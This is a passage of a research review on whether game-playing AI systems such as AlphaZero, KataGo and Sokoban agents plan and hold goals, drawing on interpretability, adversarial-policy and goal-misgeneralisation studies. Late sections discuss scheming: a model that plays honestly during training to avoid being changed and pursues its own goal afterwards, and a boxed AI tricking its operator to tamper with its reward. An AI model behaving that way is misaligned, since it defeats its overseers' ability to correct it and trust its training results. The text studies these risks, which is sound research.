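Cruz admits that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. It might have learned, for instance, that a knight sacrifice near the king works when a rook can reach the open file, and information about h4 would matter for that pattern too. A pattern this flexible may not differ sharply from a short calculation. The experiments are much harder to reconcile with a list that stores a move for each position, because such a list has no component that handles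 the rook's future square.

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from earlier layers of Leela's network directly into the part that outputs move probabilities. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

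Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles and got results similar to those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. They also found that the late layers put more weight on safe play, so they steered the activations in layer 13 to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides solutions the network has already found. The same steering also solved about a third of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than uncover finished solutions. Steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. The experiment is still strong evidence that caution helps determine the network's moves.

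The training objective doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. Caution is probably a good habit in most of the positions that did come up.

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, estimates the result of the game. The researchers compared its estimates for the positions after the winning move and after the move it preferred. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was better after the winning move. But the bare network never makes this comparison. It outputs the estimate separately from the move probabilities, and comparing moves by their estimates requires running it again on each new position. So a good estimate of who is winning doesn't show that the network chooses its moves by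 it, which the internal reading of "wants to win" requires.

### Plans in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from the results of searches, so its look-ahead may only imitate those searches. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban avoid this problem because their networks learned from rewards alone, by a *model-free* method, which means they had no built-in simulator of the game and no search to copy. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

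In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. The researchers trained probes to predict which way the agent would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when the first route turned out to be blocked.

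To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They changed the activations so that the plan would avoid the short route and start along the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size in random directions.

| Layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random change | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random change |
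|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests mostly on examples of routes that improved. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a similar network and could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. But they found no sign that the network assigns values to complete plans and chooses the best, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense.

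Extra time did improve the agent's plans. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers trained other versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those agents stood still instead of walking around. The agent seems to give up a little reward early for a better chance at the 10 points for finishing the level.

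When researchers in the same study forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This bears on whether the agent pursues a goal or just follows a route, because a stored sequence of moves wouldn't recover in this way.

### What the Sokoban network steers by

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network has what amounts to several maps of the grid for each direction of movement. A high number on a square of the "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. Plans form as follows:

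1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers wins.

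When the researchers erased what these maps had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58 percentage points. Doing the same to the network's other maps lowered it by about 10 points.

The researchers describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a term in AI safety for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the numbers on the maps act as a learned value function, because they rise for paths that reach a target, fall for paths that hit an obstacle, and determine which of several competing paths wins. They say these values differ from the training reward, which includes a penalty for every step, because the values don't reflect the length of a path. The agent tends to take short routes only because a short path usually connects to a target sooner and then suppresses the competing paths. The researchers exploited this to make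 the agent take the longer of two paths.

Calling these numbers values is debatable. AlphaZero estimates how good a position is separately from the probability of playing each move, whereas the Sokoban network uses a single number to indicate both that a path works and that the agent will follow it. That number may be closer to a record of which paths connect than to a measure of how good they are. Still, the finding supports the claim that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. The designers penalised slowness, and training produced a mechanism that is usually quick but doesn't measure speed.

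The targets, the squares where the boxes have to end up, have a clearer role. Plans grow backwards from them, so they help determine the pushes that take the boxes there. This is better evidence for the internal reading than anything in the studies of Leela, which altered information about squares, future moves and safety but not about who wins. A more direct test would be to find activations that represent winning and reverse them. If the network selects moves that lead to winning, it should then play skilfully to lose, whereas damage to something else would only make it play badly.

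Sokoban is also an easy place to find such a mechanism because the solved state is visible on the board as a set of target squares, whereas checkmate can take many forms. The network's layout matches the grid too, so it can represent each part of a plan at the square involved. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

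Like the Sokoban network, OpenAI Five learned from rewards, has a memory and plays without search. These similarities make it more plausible that its network plans. But Dota 2 isn't played on a small grid, and OpenAI Five's network has over a hundred times as many parameters, so it could work quite differently.

None of these plans continues past the end of an episode. The Sokoban plan leads to the last target, and Leela's look-ahead covers at most a few moves of the current game. How far a network plans ahead doesn't settle whether it has preferences about later games. A network that planned fifty moves ahead could still have no such preferences, and one that planned only two moves ahead could in principle favour moves that help it in later games. The experiments measured only how the networks choose within a game or level, so they aren't evidence for or against preferences beyond it.

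### When programmers write the search

DeepMind's engineers wrote the rule that makes the full AlphaZero favour moves with better estimated results, so the rule didn't come from training. One could therefore say that the goal of winning belongs to the engineers and AlphaZero only supplies the estimates they need to pursue it.

But every goal has an origin. If a goal that programmers wrote belongs to the programmers, then a goal that came from training should belong to whoever chose the rewards, and human desires should belong to natural selection. The internal reading is about what selects the moves now, and AlphaZero selects them by comparing estimated results, whoever wrote that procedure.

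The boundary between the written and learned parts also shifts during training, as the network learns to propose moves that only the search found at first.

How closely the play follows the result does depend on the written search. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela's network alone plays a move other than the winning one, often a safe move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine plays the winning move if it has enough time to search, although the network's bias makes this take longer. The full engine can therefore choose moves according to whether they win in positions where its network alone does not.

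The rule a system uses to choose moves is also easier to find and change if people wrote it. AlphaZero's engineers can read the rule that prefers higher estimates because they wrote it. The corresponding rule in the Sokoban network was not written by anyone, so researchers had to inspect the network's maps one by one to discover that the penalty for slowness was missing.

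## How game players behave when the game changes

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the board and the rules and searches possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that a player who gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the program with the table loses to nearly anyone.

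Completing a line now loses, so an opponent can beat the table player by not blocking it. Whenever the table player has two marks in a line and the third square is free, its table lists that square as the move, because completing the line used to win. The searching program finds that this move now loses and plays elsewhere if it can.

Shah argues that when people say a system has a goal, they are predicting what it will do in situations where they haven't seen it. In ordinary noughts and crosses, "it wants to win" and "it follows this table" predict the same moves, so watching more ordinary games can't provide evidence for one description over the other. People who worry that an AI system would stop them from switching it off are also using a goal they think it has to predict what it would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

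The searching program adapts only because it reads the rules. Suppose another program searches just as thoroughly, but its programmer wrote "three in a row wins" into the code. After the reversal, it would lose as reliably as the table does, but it would still find clever ways to get three in a row, even on a larger board where the table has no entries. Its goal is to get three in a row, which was the same as winning before the rules changed. So a player that loses the changed game may still have a goal, and one has to look at how it loses to find out.

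### AlphaZero under new rules

AlphaZero's search follows whatever rules its engineers supply, but its network learned from one version of the game. Suppose the engineers switched it to a form of chess in which giving checkmate loses, without retraining it. Whenever a simulation reached checkmate, the program would score it by the new rules, so the search would avoid giving mate in the next few moves. But the network would score unfinished positions, and it would still predict who would win at ordinary chess. AlphaZero would therefore spend most of the game building up attacks that lead to mate, and avoid mate only once its search could reach it.

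Changing the sign of the network's estimates wouldn't fix this, because the estimates predict the result between two players who are both trying to give checkmate. A milder change, such as abolishing castling, would probably do much less harm, since most positions would still favour the same side. How well AlphaZero does on Shah's test depends on which rule changes and how close the game is to its end.

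Without its search, AlphaZero looks more like the table. Adam Shimi's *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares Shah's two players using a distinction from psychology. Knowledge of consequences controls goal-directed behaviour, while a familiar stimulus triggers a habit. A rat that has learned a maze's layout can quickly change its route when something changes, but a rat that has learned only which way to turn at each corner needs new experience first. On this comparison, the behaviour of a network that maps positions straight to moves is habitual.

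Shah disagreed in the discussion of the essay. He thought that AlphaZero without search and OpenAI Five still seem fairly goal-directed, and that habit and goal-directedness lie on a smooth spectrum. Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela's network, which gives his view some support.

### Positions that KataGo misjudges

An opponent that plays strangely enough can also make a game unfamiliar to a program, even when the rules stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and plays far better than any human.

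The researchers gave their program, the *adversary*, a search like AlphaZero's, except that it took KataGo's replies from a copy of KataGo's network instead of assuming an opponent like itself. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and moved on to a stronger copy whenever it won often enough.

When KataGo played without search, the researchers' first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

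The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. But the adversary loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

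KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer network. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, and tried two others. For one, they alternated between improving the attacker and improving KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type was causing the fault. They then trained an attacker against each defended program. All three results are for programs running 65,536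 simulations per move.

| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The successful attacks still used rings. Humans find the variations similar and equally easy to defend against, but the defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

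These losses are weak evidence that KataGo wasn't playing to win. Wang and colleagues found that during the games it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its moves make sense for a player that compares positions by who is winning but badly misjudges this one. When the researchers raised the search limit from 4,096 simulations per move to ten million, the adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, although the second figure comes from only 50 games. The network was the same, so KataGo lost less often only because it looked further ahead.

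The losses are a bigger problem for the predictive reading of "wants to win". An observer who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and had superhuman skill would have expected it to save the ring. Someone who knew about the flaw in its network would have predicted the game much better.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, partly to look for weaknesses like KataGo's. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one Dota 2 program, and wanted to learn how vulnerable the team version was to them. Berner and colleagues report that 29 of the 3,193 teams won a total of 42 games. OpenAI Five lost about 1% of the games that people didn't abandon.

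The losses weren't spread evenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games and only three other teams won three in a row, though GamesBeat gives a slightly lower count of such streaks. Luck is a poor explanation for ten straight wins, because even a team with a 50% chance in each game would manage it only about once in a thousand attempts. ONE Esports attributes the streak to consistent *split-pushing*, in which players spread out and attack different parts of the map instead of gathering for a fight.

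The strategy could keep working because OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes. A human team that lost twice to the same plan would try something else in the third game, but OpenAI Five had the same parameters in its tenth loss as in its first.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions, so it encountered only strategies that some version of it had used. Shah gives the example of heroes who stand still to turn invisible. Anyone who knows how the system was trained can guess that it hasn't seen this strategy and will probably handle it badly.

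When the game itself changed, engineers adapted the system. Dota 2's publisher, Valve, releases new versions from time to time, and OpenAI moved the system to one of them eight days before the match against OG. The team used methods it called *surgery* to carry the old network's skills over to a new version, then trained it further. It did this more than twenty times in ten months, both for changes to the game and for its own changes.

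Yet OpenAI Five handled some new situations well. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could play alongside humans without extra training, which surprised its developers. In an earlier exhibition, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up of heroes for the system, and OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began. KataGo's estimates were much less accurate when it was about to lose a ring of stones.

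The public results fit two explanations. OpenAI Five may have been trying to win but misjudged what a scattered opponent was doing, or it may have had many habits that suited the games it had played against itself. The check that worked for KataGo, extending its search to see whether its play improved, isn't possible here because OpenAI Five had no search.

### When the coin moves

Some agents fail in a new situation while still doing something else very well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games and then moved the object that had earned the reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. For the test, the researchers put it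 in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. They contrast this with a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

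Reaching the coin is imperfect evidence that an agent is pursuing it, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Another test compared the CoinRun network's two outputs, which, like those of OpenAI Five's network, are action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the agent had been following this estimate, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Training on one reward had left the two outputs with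 different substitutes for the coin, the end wall for the estimate and moving right for the actions. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, uses both outputs to choose each move.

In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave them levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

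More varied training usually prevents this. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explained why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of the maze in all but a fraction α of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α points per level on average. If α is 0.01, its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never reaches the best score exactly, so it can end with a mouse that still always runs to the corner.

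In their experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the wrong target until it differed from the right one in about 10% of levels, though 1% was enough in one of the three games. The researchers also tried methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a gap called *regret*. The most advanced version, which computed the best score exactly, worked well at every nonzero proportion they tested, down to one level in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score did worse than training on random levels in the game with keys and chests.

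For AlphaZero, α is zero. The side that gave checkmate won every time, so nothing in training could distinguish the goal "win" from the goal "give checkmate". The two goals would first differ in the reversed game.

### Failing at a goal and not having one

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes studies like the one on CoinRun as the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously in trained systems. This seems too strong for CoinRun, since "run right and jump over things" is little more than a habit. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment, which is better evidence. They trained a mouse on mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still found its way to that corner. Each maze had a different layout, so no fixed sequence of turns would have got it there.

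Langosco and colleagues also tested their distinction on a small grid, using the method from *Agents and Devices*, which compares goals with fixed rules as explanations of behaviour. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a player that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

Bad judgement isn't always easy to distinguish from a wrong target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that to evaluate a target, an agent has to work out whether and how it could reach it, which depends on the agent's capability. KataGo's ring is a good example, because a program can favor winning positions only if it can identify them, and to do that it has to predict how the game would continue.

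Shimi argues in *Focus* that failure alone is weak evidence about whether a system has a goal. It makes sense to predict AlphaGo's behaviour by assuming that it aims to win at Go. AlphaGo would lose consistently to AlphaZero, which is a stronger player, but it would be strange to say that AlphaGo stops aiming to win in those games.

He therefore proposed a standard that doesn't require success. Take the policies that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded winning, with different amounts of training, and measure how close the player's policy comes to any of them. A half-trained program would then count as aiming to win, since half-trained programs are in the set. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness includes weak players for a similar reason.)

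Shah agreed that a goal doesn't require full competence, but he objected to using trained programs as the standard. These programs usually cope badly with new situations, and Shah considers coping with them a key feature of having a goal. The simplest learning methods keep a table and change one entry at a time, so what they learn in one position has no effect on any other. A program that does badly outside its training could score well on Shimi's measure because the programs it is compared with do badly there too.

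Shah thought that training the programs in the set until they had visited every situation would be unfair in the opposite direction. Someone who likes sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. A program that had already tried everything would have known to avoid it, so the measure would count the bite as evidence against wanting sweet things. Shimi accepted the example, though he thought a person who rarely made such mistakes would still score well. He also said his measure covered only one aspect of goal-directedness.

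When KataGo first encountered a ring of stones, it chose badly because it misjudged the position, and self-play had hardly prepared it for such positions. That excuse is weaker for the later versions, which had trained on many rings and still misplayed new ones that an amateur would handle easily.

Explaining failures this way is also risky, because "it wanted to win but misjudged the position" can be made to fit any behavior. We could even say that the knight-shuffling chess program wants to win and believes that knight moves are the way to do it. Shah's requirement prevents this because there must be new situations in which the player acts in ways that serve its supposed goal. AlphaZero easily meets this requirement in ordinary chess, where most middlegames lead to positions it has never seen and it still finds strong moves.

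Reversed chess would be a harder test for anyone. A grandmaster would also play it badly at first because of habits from ordinary chess, but would know from the first move that their old judgements about who is winning were unreliable, and would reconsider what to aim for. AlphaZero's search would keep using the network's estimates, because nothing in its design checks whether they still apply.

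## When a preference carries over from one game to the next

A program whose objective covers only the current game makes the same moves as one whose objective is to win as many games as possible, except when a worse result now would lead to better results later. Game engines rarely face such a choice, and some argue that far more capable systems needn't face it either.

Drexler argues that we gain little by treating a stable system that performs bounded, episodic tasks as an agent with preferences about future states of the world. His example is a translation program, whose task ends once it has returned a text in another language. More knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations, but wouldn't give it a reason to influence what people ask it to translate tomorrow.

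Drexler is partly replying to the argument that agents with almost any goal will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. He points out that this argument depends on goals that concern the future. He expects stronger optimisation to make a system more focused, as long as its objective is bounded in space, time and scope and penalises the use of resources.

### A match of two games

Suppose a chess program plays two games against the same opponent, who prepares for game 2 by studying game 1. The program has a strong opening. If it plays honestly, using its best opening in both games, it wins each with probability 0.6. If it hides that opening in game 1, it wins that game with probability 0.5. The opponent then prepares for the wrong opening, and the program wins game 2 with probability 0.8. (The numbers are invented, and there are no draws.)

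| Plan | Game 1 | Game 2 | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hiding the opening | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A program that maximises its result in the current game plays honestly, because that gives it an average of 0.6 wins in that game rather than 0.5. A program that maximises its wins over the match hides the opening, because that gives it an average of 1.3 wins over the two games rather than 1.2. Hiding also raises its chance of winning both games from 36% to 40% and lowers its chance of losing both from 16% to 10%.

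An objective can also give the next game partial weight. If a win in game 2 counts δ times as much as a win in game 1, honest play is worth 0.6 + 0.6δ and hiding is worth 0.5 + 0.8δ, so hiding is better whenever δ is above 0.5. A per-game objective sets δ to 0. Changing OpenAI Five's discount factor would leave δ at 0, because that factor applies only within a game.

Training on single games gives no credit for the sacrifice. Suppose the program hides its opening with probability p, and training adjusts p through a single parameter that can take any value, using the standard S-shaped function to turn it into a probability. When each game is scored separately, the average push on that parameter from game 1 is

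p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 0.6)

At p = 0.5 this is −0.025, so training makes hiding less likely. If the score is the match total instead, the last bracket becomes (1.3 − 1.2) and the result is +0.025, so training makes hiding more likely.

The extra wins in game 2 still affect training, but the algorithm credits them to the moves of game 2. The program can therefore learn that its strong opening works well against an unprepared opponent without learning to keep the opponent unprepared.

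Hiding an opening is worthwhile only if the score covers both games and something carries over from one to the other, in this case the opponent's preparation. To hide its opening at the right time, a player also needs some way to tell which game it is in, and AlphaZero's input doesn't include that information.

### The sealed room

A sufficiently capable system might find ways to raise its score that its designers didn't foresee. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a per-episode objective would still contain one such system, a theoretical program called BoMAI.

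BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator returns to start it.

At every step, BoMAI chooses the action that maximises the expected sum of the remaining rewards in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the episode's rewards. Taking over the outside world would therefore earn it no more reward, even if it knew exactly how to do it.

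BoMAI remembers every earlier episode and uses them to improve its model of the world, but this memory doesn't give it a preference about later episodes. A chess program could likewise study all its past games and still have no reason to give up anything in the current game for the sake of the next.

Exploration is harder to fit into such a design, because trying something new often lowers reward in the current episode and raises it only in later ones. Cohen and colleagues solve this by having a human mentor choose the actions for some whole episodes. The probability of such an episode depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, and falls towards zero over time. Because this rule is separate from BoMAI's own choice of actions, BoMAI never has to give up reward in one episode to gain more in later ones.

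The safety proof relies on four main assumptions:

1. The true description of the world is among the possibilities BoMAI considers from the start.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world, and those changes affect its rewards for the same episode, needs more memory than a true model.
3. No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
4. Nobody has tampered with the computer.

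The need for the memory assumption is the least obvious. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and its experience may fit two theories equally well. In one, the reward is what the operator gives, and in the other, it is whatever number the computer's memory holds. Under the second theory, BoMAI might benefit from tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory during an episode, expecting this to rule out models that track the outside world during that episode.

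As this preference gets stronger, the probability that BoMAI plans only with harmless models from some episode onwards approaches 1. The theorem doesn't establish when that episode comes, so it guarantees nothing about the early ones. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin, consisting mainly of a comparison of reinforcement learning programs in which the better performers used more memory in larger environments.

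The result supports Drexler's view that great capability doesn't require goals about the distant future. But nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. The proof also concerns a program whose code explicitly maximises reward within the episode, whereas training a network only selects for networks that earn high per-episode rewards, and the surrounding training process may select for other things.

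### Selection from outside

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a choice much like the one in the two-game match. A learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present choice and the one before:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
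|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward in the present round by 0.5 and raises the reward in the next round by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which makes only the present round's reward count, so the learner should defect. With an ordinary training algorithm, it almost always defected.

They then added an outer layer called *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though the reward and the discount factor had not changed.

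Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An algorithm that compares learners' overall results therefore tends to copy the ones that have been cooperating. Similarly, engineers could train chess programs on single games and then copy the ones that did best over two-game matches. This would favour programs that hide their openings, even though each program's own training discourages hiding them.

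This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer layer. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its last action cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimated reward for cooperating can then be about as high as for defecting, even though cooperating always earns less in the present round.

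The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee behaviour that ignores later rewards. It doesn't show that these learners cared about the future, because they had only a single decision to make.

To remedy this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. In the chess match, this would mean having a different program play game 2. This reduced cooperation to almost the level of ordinary training in most settings, though with ten learners and very frequent copying it was still as high as 20%. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed those interests faster.

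An outer layer that scores many games isn't enough to make a preference carry over from one game to the next. The developers of the points-trained Go program also chose between whole networks by their results over many games, but no game affected the next, so a network had nothing to gain by sacrificing one game for another. AlphaZero's self-play games were also separate.

Drexler allows for pressures of this sort. Software that doesn't provide a valued service tends to disappear, so a whole industry can drift towards programs that avoid being scrapped without any program planning it. He also writes that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, and that their unintended emergence in AI must be a real concern.

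### Learning across episodes by design

Some researchers reward an agent on purpose for how its actions in one episode affect later ones, to train systems that learn new tasks quickly. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the training score is the total reward over a *trial*, a series of episodes in the same environment. The network keeps its memory between episodes and loses it when the trial ends. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective implicitly requires the agent to explore quickly so that it can earn more in the later episodes.

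One of the tests used slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A player who cares only about the present pull should always choose the machine with the best record so far. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, that strategy earned 402.8 on average, while the trained network earned 438.9. With 5 machines and only 10 pulls, the difference was much smaller, 6.6 against 6.7, because the network had little time to use anything it learned from trying an unpromising machine.

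Duan and colleagues also had the network search for a target in small mazes. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. This shows that the network used what it remembered, but not that it sacrificed performance in the first episode to do better in the second, because finding the target quickly was also the best plan for the first episode.

Recent work applies the same idea to agents built on language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains them on series of episodes, with a discount factor for rewards in later episodes that corresponds to δ in the two-game match. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, has an option to give no reward for chosen exploratory episodes, so that only the other episodes contribute to learning.

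*MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before, and adds the discounted return from later episodes. In the two-game match, with no discounting inside a game, honest play would be worth 0.6 + δ(0.6 − 0.6), and hiding the opening would be worth 0.5 + δ(0.8 − 0.5). Hiding is better once δ exceeds one third, compared with one half under the ordinary total, because a poor result in game 1 leaves more room for improvement. At δ = 1, the result of game 1 cancels out, and the program would lose no reward by throwing that game to do better in game 2.

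An agent may explore without preferring later rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports experiments that trained agents on simple tasks, including a choice between three slot machines, and then removed all credit for rewards in later episodes. The agents still explored, with no appreciable loss in performance. Their choices were varied at first and became more settled as they gathered experience. Exploration depended on the agents having enough memory and on the same environment recurring often enough for earlier experience to be useful.

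A player with no idea which machine is best gives up nothing by trying a new one, so exploration alone is weak evidence of a cross-episode preference. The chess match would be a better test, because hiding the opening is known to hurt the player's chances in game 1. Testers would still have to check that the player hides the opening when the player benefits from game 2 and stops when it doesn't.

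### Goals that training doesn't ask for

A system might also come to care about later episodes even though training rewards only the current one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where he defines *beyond-episode goals* as goals that extend past the period that training actively pressures a model to optimise over. That period, the "episode", may be longer than a single game. For instance, if population-based training rewards cooperation across rounds, the episode covers more than one round, whatever the learner's own discount factor is.

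When games don't affect each other, a chess program that wants to win the current game gets the same scores as one that wants to win as many games as possible over its lifetime, so training on single games doesn't favor either.

Suppose training included matches like the one above but still scored each game separately. The program with the lifetime goal would hide its opening and win only half of its first games, while the program with the single-game goal would win 60%. Training would therefore favor the single-game goal.

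That pressure could fail if the program with the lifetime goal knew it was in training. It might play honestly to avoid being changed, then go back to hiding its openings once training was over. Its scores would then match the other program's. Carlsmith is concerned with a more serious version, in which a model seeks reward during training because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power later.

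He describes two ways such a goal could arise. Training might produce the goal for unrelated reasons, and the model might later work out that scoring well in training would serve that goal. Or training might favour the goal because a model that has it tries harder to score well. The second is less plausible for a chess program that already tries to win every game, since a lifetime goal could hardly improve its play.

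Both routes require a system that can represent the world beyond its current task, and AlphaZero shows no sign of doing so. The argument is stronger for systems that know about their own training, but it shows only that training within episodes does not rule out goals that extend beyond an episode, not that such goals are likely.

### A longer game or another kind of aim

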